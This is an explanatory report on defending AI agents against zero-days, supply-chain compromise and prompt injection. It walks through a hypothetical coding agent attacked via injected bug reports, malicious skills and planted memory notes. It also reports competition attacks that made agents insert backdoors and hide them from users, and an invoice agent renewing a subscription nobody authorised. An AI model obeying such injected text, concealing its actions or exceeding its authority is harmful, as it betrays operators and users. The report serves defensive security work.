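# Securing AI agents against zero-day exploits and supply-chain compromise

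## How an AI agent can be compromised

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Organisations can deploy these systems with little or no human oversight, and they often give them long-lived passwords or keys so that the work does not stall.

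An attacker who takes control of an agent can use its keys. The attacker can get in through a flaw in the agent's software that nobody has fixed yet, or by tampering with a component the operator trusts. Ordinary servers face both dangers, but agents face a third because text they read while working can change what they do next.

### The parts of a deployed agent

A hypothetical software company runs a coding agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the company can delete and recreate at will. The company publishes some of its code, and anyone on the internet can file a bug report about that code. Each morning the agent reads the new reports, installs any software packages it needs to run the code, tries to reproduce the bugs, writes a fix, runs the tests and proposes the change to a human developer. It keeps a memory file with notes on the project's layout and on fixes that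 failed. It also holds two secrets: a repository token, which lets it change the company's code, and a cloud key, which lets it start test servers and read a storage area.

The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to run a command or call a service. The company uses a model hosted by an outside provider, so file contents and command output leave the virtual machine for the provider's servers. The harness is the software that carries out the model's requests and connects the model to its instructions, memory, tools and execution environment. Isolation depends on that environment and the controls around it; OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a harness does not isolate anything by itself.

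Tools are the actions that the harness offers the model, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Some tools come from tool servers, which are separate programs that offer actions or data, usually through a shared interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The coding agent uses a tool server to search the company's support tickets. A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. In a February 2026 analysis of the self-hosted agent software OpenClaw, Microsoft's Defender researchers equated installing a skill with installing privileged code, even though a skill may look like documentation.

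*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent's memory into the active conversation, stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. The coding agent's memory file persists across sessions, so a sentence added to it today can affect a fix the agent makes next month.

The remaining parts are found on any server. The credentials are the token and the key. The host machine is the virtual machine with its operating system, and a flaw there is in effect a flaw in the agent. The update channel delivers new versions of the harness, the packages, the tool servers and the operating system, including fixes, but it can also deliver an attacker's code.

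A company that rents an agent on a managed platform leaves much of this to the provider, though it still decides which data and accounts the agent may use. The company in the example hosts its own agent, so it is responsible for the machine, the extensions and the stored state. It also sets the blast radius, which is the harm a captured agent can still do with every enforced control in place. That could extend to everything the company runs if the agent holds an administrator's cloud key, but it is limited to one repository if the agent holds only a token that can write there.

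### Flaws, suppliers and injected text

The traditional defence of a server is hardening. NIST has defined it narrowly, as eliminating a means of attack by patching flaws and turning off nonessential services. The Open Source Security Foundation quotes that definition in its glossary but also counts measures that reduce a risk without eliminating it (OpenSSF, 2025). In this wider sense, hardening means reducing the ways into a system by removing features, restricting settings, patching and checking components. For the coding agent, it would include deleting the unused mail service that came with the machine's standard image and inspecting packages before installing them.

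A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maintainer has released a fix. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) count only flaws that somebody maliciously exploited before a patch was public, so they exclude any flaw that an attacker has found but not yet used.

Suppose the virtual machine has a library for unpacking compressed files, and the library contains a zero-day flaw. An attacker files a bug report and attaches a malicious archive that supposedly contains a log. The agent unpacks it as it would any log, and the library runs the attacker's code under the agent's account. The model has made no error of judgment, and the operator has installed every available update. No patch exists yet because the maintainer either does not know about the flaw or has not finished fixing it.

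Once the maintainer publishes a fix, a zero-day becomes a known flaw that endangers only operators who have not installed the update. All the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues recorded for 2025 now have fixes, but they are still not harmless. In their discussion of Chinese espionage groups, Charrier and colleagues report that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its widespread exploitation by several groups is shrinking, which leaves an operator who is slow to update little better off than if the fix did not exist.

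A supply-chain compromise reaches the victim through a component, update or service that the victim trusts. MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes it as tampering with a product before the final consumer receives it. Attackers can tamper with development tools, source code repositories, open-source dependencies or the update mechanism. They can also use one compromised supplier to reach another.

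The clearest example for the coding agent is a malicious package. An attacker steals the publishing account of a volunteer who maintains a small testing library and releases a new version containing malicious code. The agent installs it while reproducing a bug, perhaps without choosing it, since installing one package often installs others it depends on. Common package managers let a package run its own code during installation (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), so the attacker's code can copy the repository token before the agent uses the library.

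Access rules do little against malicious code hidden in a library the operator has approved. The company's firewall permits connections to the package registry, the agent's account is allowed to install software, and the library is on the approved list. The attacker's code gets in with the library even though every rule works as intended.

Tool servers can similarly change without any action by the operator. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that is read-only when a company approves it, but exposes a new write action or a new destination after an update. Such a change can expand what the agent can do even if it isn't malicious.

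Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It requires neither a flaw in code nor a tampered component. For example, a bug report might claim that the fault appears only with a particular package installed, and ask whoever investigates to install it and paste the machine's settings into a reply. The model may comply with this request even though a careful developer would question it.

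Chu traces this weakness to an inverted order of trust. An agent should give the most weight to the developer's instructions, then the operator's, then the user's, and the least to material from the environment (web pages, files and tool output). In practice, most agents treat tool output as authoritative. Chu attributes every tool-layer attack in the survey to this inversion, but that finding depends on a single author's classification of 116 papers. The mechanism itself is easier to accept, because harnesses typically feed tool output back into the model's context without explicitly marking it as less trustworthy than the user's request.

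### How an agent differs from an ordinary server

Zero-days and bad packages can also affect an ordinary web server, and NIST lists flaws in authentication or memory handling among the risks that agents share with other software. Its request for information focused on the risks that the model adds, including indirect prompt injection (which arrives in outside material), poisoned training data, and models that pursue the wrong objective even without an attacker. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found broad agreement among respondents that agents bring novel threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adaptation.

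One of the replies, the Center for New American Security's *Agent Security RFI*, contrasts conventional software, which executes predefined instructions, with agents, which interpret their inputs and choose their own actions. An organisation that uses an agent therefore has to trust its judgment as well as its execution.

Yang and colleagues contrast conventional programs, whose developers declare and check their libraries before deployment, with agents that assemble the components they need while running. In their example, a travel agent searches for hotels, reads a blog that promises a corporate discount, and downloads a code library the blog recommends. Nobody could have vetted that library beforehand, because nobody knew the agent would use it. Models also sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. These names recur predictably enough for an attacker to register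 one in advance and wait for an agent to request it.

Yang and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast. Many conventional projects fetch the latest version of a library at build time, which MITRE ATT&CK advises against, and an operator can restrict an agent to a fixed set of packages. But an agent whose job is to reproduce other people's bugs couldn't do some of its work with a fixed set.

The agent's output can become another agent's input. If the coding agent quotes a poisoned bug report in a public comment, other companies' agents may read the comment and quote it in turn. Yang and colleagues call this a viral agent loop. It can spread even when the code has no flaw for a maintainer to patch.

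An agent can also use valid credentials to do something nobody authorised. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, and it may infer that renewal supports its task and pay. An employee would recognise a new contractual commitment and ask someone, and conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case.

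An attacker who steers an AI agent can use the access the agent already has, which makes the attack hard to detect. Suppose a coding agent pushes changes to a repository every day, with the same token and from the same machine. A malicious push looks much like the others in the log. A monitoring system that searches for stolen passwords or strange logins will find neither, because the evidence, if any, is in the purpose of the push.

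### Two supply chains in one loop

Microsoft's analysis of OpenClaw describes how these weaknesses combine. OpenClaw can run on a workstation, a virtual machine or a container, and its users often find skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Microsoft describes the agent as drawing on two supply chains, one of untrusted code (skills and extensions) and one of untrusted instructions (outside text). Both feed the same execution loop, in which the agent reads, decides and acts with valid credentials.

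A defender therefore has to protect the agent's identity, execution and persistence. For the coding agent, identity means the token and the cloud key, execution means the command line and the package installer, and persistence means the memory file, scheduled jobs and settings that survive from one run to the next.

Microsoft describes a representative attack in five steps. An attacker publishes a malicious skill, and a developer or the agent itself installs it because it seems to fit a task. The skill's code then targets the agent's stored tokens, cached credentials, transcripts, and the files that carry instructions into future runs. With those credentials, the attacker acts through ordinary service interfaces, and the traffic often resembles legitimate automation unless monitoring and logging are strong. Finally, the attacker changes configuration to gain lasting control, which can persist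 without conventional malware on the machine. Examples include a new scheduled task, a new grant of access to an online account, or a tool that stays permanently approved.

In a variant, the attacker plants instructions in a feed that many agents check on a schedule, so one post can reach them all. The attack mainly harms agents with high authority and weak approval rules.

An attack can also move between the two supply chains. A sentence in a bug report can lead the coding agent to install a package, and code in that package can add a sentence to the memory file. The agent reads that sentence the next morning among its own notes. A defender who checks only packages or only bug reports will miss part of this attack.

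Microsoft presents its five steps as a plausible chain, not the history of one incident, and recommends its own security products in the same post. The reasoning depends on neither a real incident nor those products, since every step uses something the agent does by design. It applies best to agents that a company hosts itself. On managed platforms, the provider controls the runtime and its updates, and security work centres on account permissions, connectors and data boundaries.

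### Footholds and dwell time

A foothold is anything an attacker leaves behind that preserves or restores access. MITRE D3FEND's *Persistence* describes techniques for keeping a foothold across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. These techniques include changing configuration as well as replacing or adding code. In the coding agent's case, a foothold could be a startup script on its machine, a line in the memory file, or something outside the machine, such as a second access key that the attacker added to the repository using the agent's token.

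Footholds in an agent's memory are hard to find. Chu observes that planting one looks like a normal memory write and using it later looks like a normal memory read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its discovery or removal. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the security firm Mandiant's yearly report on the breaches it investigates, puts the global median at 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. Mandiant links the longer stays to attackers who settle on devices at the network's edge that typically lack standard monitoring. These figures cover intrusions into organisations generally, not agents in particular, but an intruder can go unnoticed in the same way on an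 agent's virtual machine if nobody monitors it.

Operators can defend against compromise in three broad ways. They can harden the agent and verify its components to keep attackers out. They can assume compromise, designing the deployment to limit what an attacker who already controls the agent or its host could do. Or they can regularly destroy the agent's environment and rebuild it from a known-good state, meaning an image, configuration and set of components that they have reason to believe are clean.

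## The case for hardening, verification and fast patching

The argument for prevention starts from the claim that most intrusions use a known flaw, a weak setting or a service the operator exposed by mistake. If that is right, an operator who closes these openings prevents most intrusions. An attacker who still wants to get in needs a zero-day or a compromised supplier, which usually takes more skill, time or money than trying a known flaw.

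Much of the software around AI agents fits this description. Self-hosted model servers and agent platforms are new, and small teams without much security expertise often connect them directly to the internet. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent security laboratory, calls the resulting risks "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Its examples include a model server with no authentication and a configuration file that discloses access keys to anyone who requests it. *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (2026), by the security practitioners Badlani and Bansal, cites a Trend Micro count of 7,000 tool servers exposed to the internet in April 2026, up from 1,467 the previous October. It is reasonable to assume that most intrusions into agents begin this way, but neither source measures the share.

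Prevention also reduces the work left for every later defence. After each suspected capture, the company with the coding agent has to read logs, replace the repository token and the cloud key, and rebuild the machine. It could do this carefully once a year but probably not every week. Badlani and Bansal cite a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 practitioners in which 63% of security alerts went unaddressed on a typical day, so a team with fewer real intrusions has a better chance of investigating each one.

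### Removing features and exposed interfaces

Deleting unused software protects even against flaws that nobody has discovered. Once the company removes the mail service from the coding agent's machine, a zero-day in that service can't harm the machine. Patching can't do this, because somebody must find a flaw before anyone can patch it.

The same reasoning applies to features that an outsider can reach. In January 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a flaw in its control interface. The interface accepted a server address from a web link and sent the stored authentication token to that address without asking the user. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that one click was enough for the attack to succeed. The attack worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser opened the connection.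 Removing the option to set the address through a link would have stopped the attack, but blocking incoming traffic would not have.

There is some evidence that this kind of hardening holds up against a capable attacker. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, and an attacker has to escape from it to reach the rest of the browser. Outside researchers had done this by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the developers froze these templates by default instead of fixing each case separately. When they later set AI models to look for escapes, they saw in the logs that the change had blocked many attempts to use this method. The models did find other ways out of the restricted process.

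Defenders have limited room to harden an agent by removing its tools. A coding agent needs a command line, a package installer and an archive extractor, and an attacker can use any of them.

### Pinning, hashes, signatures and provenance

Pinning means recording the exact version of each component and installing only that version. If the company has pinned the testing library from the earlier example, the agent keeps using the old release even after the attacker publishes a new one to the registry.

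A version number is a label, though, and someone who controls the source may be able to point it at different code. In early 2026, an attacker who had compromised the security scanner Trivy redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its build component to code that stole credentials. The automated build of LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs reach AI models, ran the poisoned component, and the compromise spread to LiteLLM. Badlani and Bansal cite the case as an example of a security tool becoming a means of attack. It also shows why a pin should include a file hash.

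A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. The installer computes the hash of the file it has downloaded, compares it with the recorded value and refuses to install the file if the two differ. A match shows that the file is the one the company recorded, but not that it was clean at the time, and the check doesn't cover anything the file downloads later. Operators can also record hashes of tool-server configurations, but a server that runs on a supplier's machine can change while its configuration file stays the same.

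A publisher creates a digital signature for a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved exactly those contents, so the protection depends on who holds the key. If a registry signs whatever an account uploads, the signature is valid even if someone uploaded the file from a stolen account.

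A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced the software. Suppose the testing library's maintainer always publishes through a hosted build service. An attacker who steals the account and uploads a release from a laptop can't supply an attestation from that service, so an installer that requires one will refuse the release. The installer must also check that the attestation lists the expected source and build service, since an attacker can obtain a valid attestation for a different project.

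Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public framework that grades this evidence. At Build Level 1, provenance exists but may be easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps. Higher levels make provenance harder to forge, but it only describes how the software was built. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, points out that a malicious skill can reach Level 3 as easily as a harmless one. In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid Level 3 provenance through the legitimate build process of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries.

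These controls were slow to reach ordinary packages. The npm registry for JavaScript introduced optional two-factor login in 2017, required it for top packages in 2022 and made provenance attestations generally available in October 2023. Most marketplaces for agent components still lack comparable controls. When the firm OX Security submitted a malicious test entry to 11 marketplaces for tool servers, nine accepted it without review. Operators who install from such a marketplace have to check the components themselves.

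### Scanning components and keeping an approved list

A scanner inspects a component before the agent loads it. It can compare a package's files with known malware or search the code for suspicious patterns, such as a script that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Skills are harder to scan because the harmful part may be a sentence in plain English. The Tencent researchers therefore use fixed rules to find known flaws in known products, and have a language model read tool servers and skills. A component may contain instructions aimed at that model, so they make the scanner treat everything it reads as untrusted.

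*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model. The scanner searches each skill file for 530 patterns and by default passes any file without a match. The model then judges the text around each match. On a test set of 1,650 skills, about 150 of them malicious, SkillGate caught 77% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. Two existing scanners wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of the harmless skills, rates that few developers would tolerate for long.

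The value of an alarm depends on how common malicious skills are. Bhardwaj cites a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. At that rate, SkillGate would catch about 12 of the 16 malicious skills in a batch of 10,000 and raise about 113 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be genuine. Most alarms would have been genuine in OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026, when Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857. The SkillGate test also assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the scanner. An attacker who tried each skill on the scanner before publishing it would probably lower the catch rate.

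An approved-component list makes these checks a rule, because the agent may install only what is on it. This also stops the agent from installing a package whose name the model invented. Each entry should have an exact version and a named owner who reviews updates and removes the component if its maintainer abandons it. Without an owner, it may be nobody's job to notice when a read-only connector gains a write action. An entry shows only that a person accepted the component, so the entry's value depends on what that person checked.

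The owner of a skill has little information about what it will do, because the open standard for skills doesn't require a skill to declare, in a form that a harness must enforce, which files, networks or commands it will use. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast skills with the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. A plugin could perform only the operations in its declared list, ran on its provider's servers, and was reviewed before publication. But plugins required programming expertise and couldn't describe complex procedures, and few developers or users adopted them.

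### Proving what a skill can do

Formal verification aims to make a skill's declared capabilities binding again and to prove that the skill stays within them. The skill's manifest, a file that describes the package, lists these capabilities as a set *D*, such as reading one folder or contacting one website. For a session with record τ, *C*(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the record, including in refused requests. Metere defines the goal as containment, which requires *C*(τ) ⊆ *D* for every session.

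Metere's method has three parts:

- Static analysis reads the skill's scripts without running them and computes the largest set of effects they could have. In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages had declared that it would contact one site and read a cache folder, and the analysis found that its script also wrote to the folder.
- A dispatcher between the model and its tools rejects any call outside *D*. Metere treats the model as an adversary, so this part works whatever the model has read.
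- A model checker goes through every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length and looks for one in which the actions carried out differ from the approved actions in the log. With 10 capabilities, one extra symbol for anything undeclared and sequences of eight calls, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million.

The proof holds only if the harness intercepts every tool call and the verification software is correct. The second assumption is demanding for the version Metere distributes, which searches scripts for patterns instead of using a full program analyser. As a precaution, it treats code that generates other code as able to do anything, but its pattern list may still miss an effect that a script produces through an unfamiliar library. The worked example also comes from Metere's own framework, enclawed.

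An error in verification would matter because verified skills get less human oversight. A companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), grades skills as unverified, declared, tested or formal. A person must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, but a tested skill may take irreversible actions within its declared set without separate approval.

Containment also doesn't prevent harmful uses of declared capabilities. A skill allowed to read the company's repository and comment on bug reports can publish private code in a comment while staying within *D*.

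Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, similarly compares what a skill declares with what its contents suggest it will do. It covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and shell commands, and four levels of access, from none to administrator. Bhardwaj proves that a skill with no reported violation can't exceed its declared access, but the theorem covers only the kinds of behaviour the tool models and the operations it extracts from the skill. It doesn't cover a command that a script assembles from fragments while running.

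On a test set of 540 synthetic skills, SkillFortify detected 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Pattern matching alone detected all 250. The tool missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which a public skill takes the name of a company's private one, because nothing inside the skill reveals the deception. Bhardwaj therefore presents the theorem as a guarantee about confinement, not as a way to detect malware. The guarantee can still help an owner decide what access to grant.

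### Automatic patching and the coding agent

Automatic patching installs fixes without waiting for a person to schedule them. It can't help before a fix exists, but it shortens the time a known flaw stays unpatched on the agent's machine. This matters more now that attackers exploit disclosed flaws sooner. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the AI company's programme to secure widely used software, recommends shorter release cycles for developers and shorter testing periods for the organisations that install their patches.

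An operator has to know which version of a program is running before using a tool to check whether it needs a fix. This can be difficult with AI software. The model server llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, and other projects use a "latest" label that moves with each release. Scanners designed for ordinary version numbers can misjudge both, so the Tencent researchers wrote their own procedure for comparing versions.

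Automatic patching also conflicts with pinning. Pinning holds back fixes until somebody changes the pin, but without it an agent may receive an attacker's release as quickly as a genuine one. One compromise is a cooldown, which delays new releases for a set time.

The table below applies each measure to the coding agent.

| Measure | Attack it stops | Attack that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Removing unused features | An exploit for the unused mail service, even a zero-day | An exploit for the archive library, which the agent needs |
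| Pinning with hashes | The attacker's new release of the testing library | A release that was already malicious when the company recorded it |
| Signatures and provenance | A release from the attacker's laptop, if the installer requires the maintainer's usual build service | Malicious code that passes through that build service |
| Scanning | A skill with recognisable instructions to steal credentials | A skill whose author has tested it against the scanner |
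| Approved list with owners | An unlisted package that a bug report recommends | A malicious update that the owner accepts |
| Formal verification | A skill whose script contacts an undeclared address | A skill that misuses a declared capability |
| Automatic patching | An exploit for the archive library once a fix exists | The same exploit before the fix |

The measures partly back each other up. If a malicious update fools the owner, the provenance check may still catch it. Most of the measures also don't depend on the agent's judgment. But none of them stops the agent from pasting the machine's settings into a reply if a bug report persuades it to.

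### Finding flaws before attackers do

The archive library's zero-day would be harmless if its maintainer had found and fixed it first. Supporters of prevention argue that AI now makes this realistic. Maintainers can run a model on their code and fix what it finds before release, whereas an attacker needs a flaw that survives into the released version. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, goes furthest in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, where he calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". He also wrote in Mozilla's announcement, quoted by SecurityWeek, that the models had found nothing an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If that remains true, defenders face many flaws but no new kinds of flaw.

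Mozilla's engineers gave a model a particular file, told it the code contained a flaw, and asked it to find the flaw and build a test that triggered it. Earlier models had produced many plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Engineers can filter out most of these false reports by running the test.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox 148. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model with restricted access, found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, although SecurityWeek had earlier inferred from the small number of separately credited flaws that many were probably minor. Most attackers would need to combine several flaws to take over the browser, so a high rating doesn't mean that a flaw would work as an attack on its own. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical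 month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, but Mozilla gives no average time per fix.

Anthropic reports a similar surge in Project Glasswing. In the first month, about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Microsoft has said its releases will contain more patches for some time.

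Anthropic has also scanned open-source software and publishes the results on a dashboard. The public entries include flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, and in runc and Firecracker, which create containers and virtual machines that an agent can run in. Another entry is a flaw in how the antivirus program ClamAV unpacks archives, similar to the flaw in the coding agent's library.

Fixing the open-source flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that already have a patch. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported. Some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

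A mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) recorded the dashboard's totals for the same day, across all severities, as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 known patches. The share with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Some of that backlog may not be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without independent review, and it can miss unannounced patches. However, outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed.

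The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details behind its figures. Anthropic says that publishing the details would endanger users who have not yet installed a fix. Its dashboard now includes a hash of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. Outsiders will be able to use the hashes to check later that the details have not changed, but they still can't judge the findings that remain secret.

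The difference between Firefox and the open-source projects seems to be largely due to who fixes the flaws. Anthropic notes that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

The coding agent's browser may therefore become much safer while its small testing library stays unpatched until a volunteer can work on it. In May, Anthropic warned that models as skilled as Mythos Preview would soon be more widely available. Attackers could then use them to find the library's flaws before they are fixed. An operator that depends on such a library can scan it with a publicly available model and offer the maintainer a fix, or stop using the library.

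## The case for assuming the agent is already compromised

Each preventive measure lets some attacks through, and one successful attack can let the attacker do anything the agent can. Microsoft's OpenClaw guidance therefore advises operators to prioritize containment and recovery instead of relying on prevention alone. Microsoft expects an agent that can browse outside content and install extensions to process malicious input eventually.

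An operator who assumes the agent is compromised can rely only on controls that still work when the agent is acting for an attacker. An instruction never to reveal passwords does not qualify, because a compromised agent can ignore it. A firewall on another machine can work, provided the agent cannot change the firewall's rules.

Some agents hardly need to be treated as already compromised. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, lists the questions the company's security team asks about a proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and how well the team can observe it. Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero for an agent that reads nothing an outsider could have written.

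The coding agent is at the other extreme. It reads strangers' bug reports, has access to private code and can send data out of the company. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by McKerchar of the security firm Sophos, takes its title phrase from the writer Simon Willison, who uses it for this combination. The company could protect the agent by removing any one of these abilities, but the agent needs all three to read the reports, see the code and deliver the fix. McKerchar regards the danger as a consequence of making the agent useful, not as a misconfiguration.

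McKerchar also concedes that the best-known cases of indirect prompt injection are research demonstrations. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% increase in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026, but a planted instruction does no harm until an agent obeys it. The argument therefore depends more on tests of what attackers can make agents do than on a record of large losses.

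### From zero trust to guidance for agents

Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and trust whatever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could often move freely between machines. Under zero trust, each service checks every request, wherever it comes from, and grants only the access the task needs. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique of Anthropic's guide, traces the approach to the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formalised in 1975. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, published the zero-trust model under that name in 2010. NIST turned it into a reference architecture for the US government with Special Publication 800-207 in 2020.

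Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, points out that zero trust traditionally expects users and programs to behave predictably within set limits, but agents don't always do so. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) therefore promotes "least agency", which adds limits on what an agent may do with its access and rules on how closely a person watches it.

The organisations that answered NIST's request for information took a similar view of the old principles. Riggs and colleagues also found that respondents saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents and thought government had a role in offering implementation guidance.

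Three companies published guidance in 2026. In February, Microsoft classed OpenClaw as untrusted code with persistent credentials. It told operators to isolate the software, give it dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data, and be ready to rebuild it. In May, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) set out a general framework with three tiers, matched to an organisation's maturity and risk tolerance. OpenAI's August guide focuses on agents that have valid access but exceed their task, as in its invoice example. OpenAI recommends limits that also hold when an agent is mistaken or pursuing the wrong goal, so the same controls cover accidents and attacks.

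These companies' agreement is weak evidence that the controls work, since all three sell AI or security products. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticizes Anthropic's paper for having no named authors or references, though it rates the security content as competent. Attempts to break the models provide better evidence for the basic premise.

### Why the model can't be the boundary

Relying on a model to recognise and refuse hostile instructions would cost less than planning for a compromised agent. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute to test whether models can be relied on in this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Its co-authors include staff of the institute and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government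 body that issued NIST's request for information.

Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as reviewing code or checking email, and let a participant write part of one item the agent would read. The participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as inserting a backdoor while fixing a bug. In most scenarios, the agent also had to conceal the action from the user when writing its final reply, because users tend to read only that reply.

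Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 unique attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even so, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

A low attack success rate protects an agent less than it seems to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 139 attempts, since 1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.502. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes in the competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off.

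Different models also share weaknesses. One group of nearly identical attacks, which present the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. They conclude that operators need defences in the system around the model as well as better model training.

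These rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed agent that runs the same models. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and developers have since replaced several of them. Clinton reports that success rates keep falling as models improve, but have not reached zero. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a separate Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025 with 22 models, in which participants could attack directly through the chat as well as through outside material.

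The case for assuming compromise holds even if the model only rarely obeys injected instructions, because an attacker can keep trying, and anyone on the internet can file another bug report. Even a model that never obeyed them would not stop the malicious archive, because the unpacking library runs the attacker's code without involving the model.

Researchers have proposed a stricter design in which the model only suggests actions and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether to carry them out. McKerchar considers Google DeepMind's version, CaMeL, promising but found that no mainstream harness had adopted it. Operators can apply the controls below without waiting for harnesses to adopt such a design.

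### A separate machine and a separate identity

Isolation limits what an attacker can reach after taking over the agent. Microsoft recommends running the agent on a dedicated virtual machine or a physical device that nobody uses for daily work. If the coding agent ran on a developer's laptop, the attacker could read the developer's email, saved passwords and other projects, whereas the agent's own virtual machine would hold only what the company put there for the agent.

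A container is a lighter alternative, but it shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker out. McKerchar prefers remote environments to local sandboxes because they separate processes and files more strongly. Many harnesses also ship with their sandbox switched off, so an operator can easily believe an agent is isolated when it isn't. Virtual machines have flaws too, including the Firecracker flaw on Anthropic's dashboard, so the software that creates them needs prompt patching. An operator who assumes the agent is compromised still depends on hardening to protect the layer underneath.

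The operator also has to decide which parts of the agent to isolate. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, in a virtual machine that shared only a selected folder with the user's computer. To improve reliability, it later moved the loop that directs the agent onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine. The virtual machine still confines any malicious package the agent runs, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in the loop would now have access to the user's computer.

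The agent also needs its own account. If it used a developer's account, its pushes would appear in the log under the developer's name, and disabling the account would also lock the developer out. OpenAI recommends recording the agent, the task and the person who requested it separately, so that an investigator can tell on whose authority the agent acted.
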